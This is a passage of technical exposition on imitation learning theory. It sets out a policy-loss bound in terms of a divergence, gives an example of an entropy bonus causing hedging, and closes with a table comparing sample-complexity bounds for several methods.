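policy loss ≤ H · √(D/2).

This step, which is not in the paper, gives a guarantee for every bounded reward. The guarantee depends on how well some linear reward predicts the expert's behaviour, not on how close that reward is to the true one. A divergence D of 0.02 limits the loss to a tenth of the maximum, but when D is 2 or more, the bound is no lower than the maximum. Since D adds up over a trajectory, small differences at each step can make it large in a long task.

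In the fork, every reward that is linear in the constant feature is constant. If neither branch allows more random behaviour later, the bonus for randomness makes the learner choose each branch with probability 1/2. The divergence from an expert who always takes the good branch is then ln 2 ≈ 0.69, however much data the learner has. The bonus thus gives the learner a reason to hedge, which plain feature matching does not.

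The paper also explains why likelihood works here but can fail in Joshi and colleagues' question-answering setting. With unlimited data, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's method is equivalent to maximum likelihood over the soft-optimal policies of the rewards in the class. Each reward has exactly one soft-optimal policy, so a small class of rewards gives a small class of policies. In the question-answering setting, one reward can have millions of optimal policies, and the likelihood also depends on choices among them that don't affect the reward.

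The table below uses H for the horizon in both the discounted and the fixed-length settings. It omits constants and most logarithmic factors. The last column gives how much data is needed to bring the loss to within x of whatever loss would remain with unlimited data.

| Method | Assumption about the reward | Assumption about the policy | Bound on policy loss | Data cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching with k features | Within ε_R of an allowed weighted sum | Learner can play any policy | 2ε_R·H + H√(k ln k/m) | k ln k · H²/x² |
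| Matching all frequencies | Any bounded reward | Learner can play the expert's policy | H√(\|S\|/m) | \|S\|H²/x² |
| STILE | Any bounded reward | Finite class, with or without the expert | 3H · (smallest distance D) + H√(ln\|Π\|/m) | ln\|Π\| · H²/x² recorded pairs |
| GUITAR | In the class 𝓡 | Small completeness error ε_Π | H·ε_Π + optimisation errors | Bound quoted is for unlimited demonstrations |
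| Behavioural cloning in a finite process | Any bounded reward | Learner can play the expert's policy | \|S\|H²/m | \|S\|H²/x |
| Joshi and colleagues' learner (one step) | In the finite class 𝓡 | Any expert | √(Δ ln\|𝓡\|/m) + ln\|𝓡\|/m | ln\|𝓡\|/x for an optimal expert |
| Soft-optimal policies for linear rewards, with Pinsker's inequality | Any bounded reward | With or without the expert | H√(D/2), with D the divergence | Excess divergence falls as 1/m |
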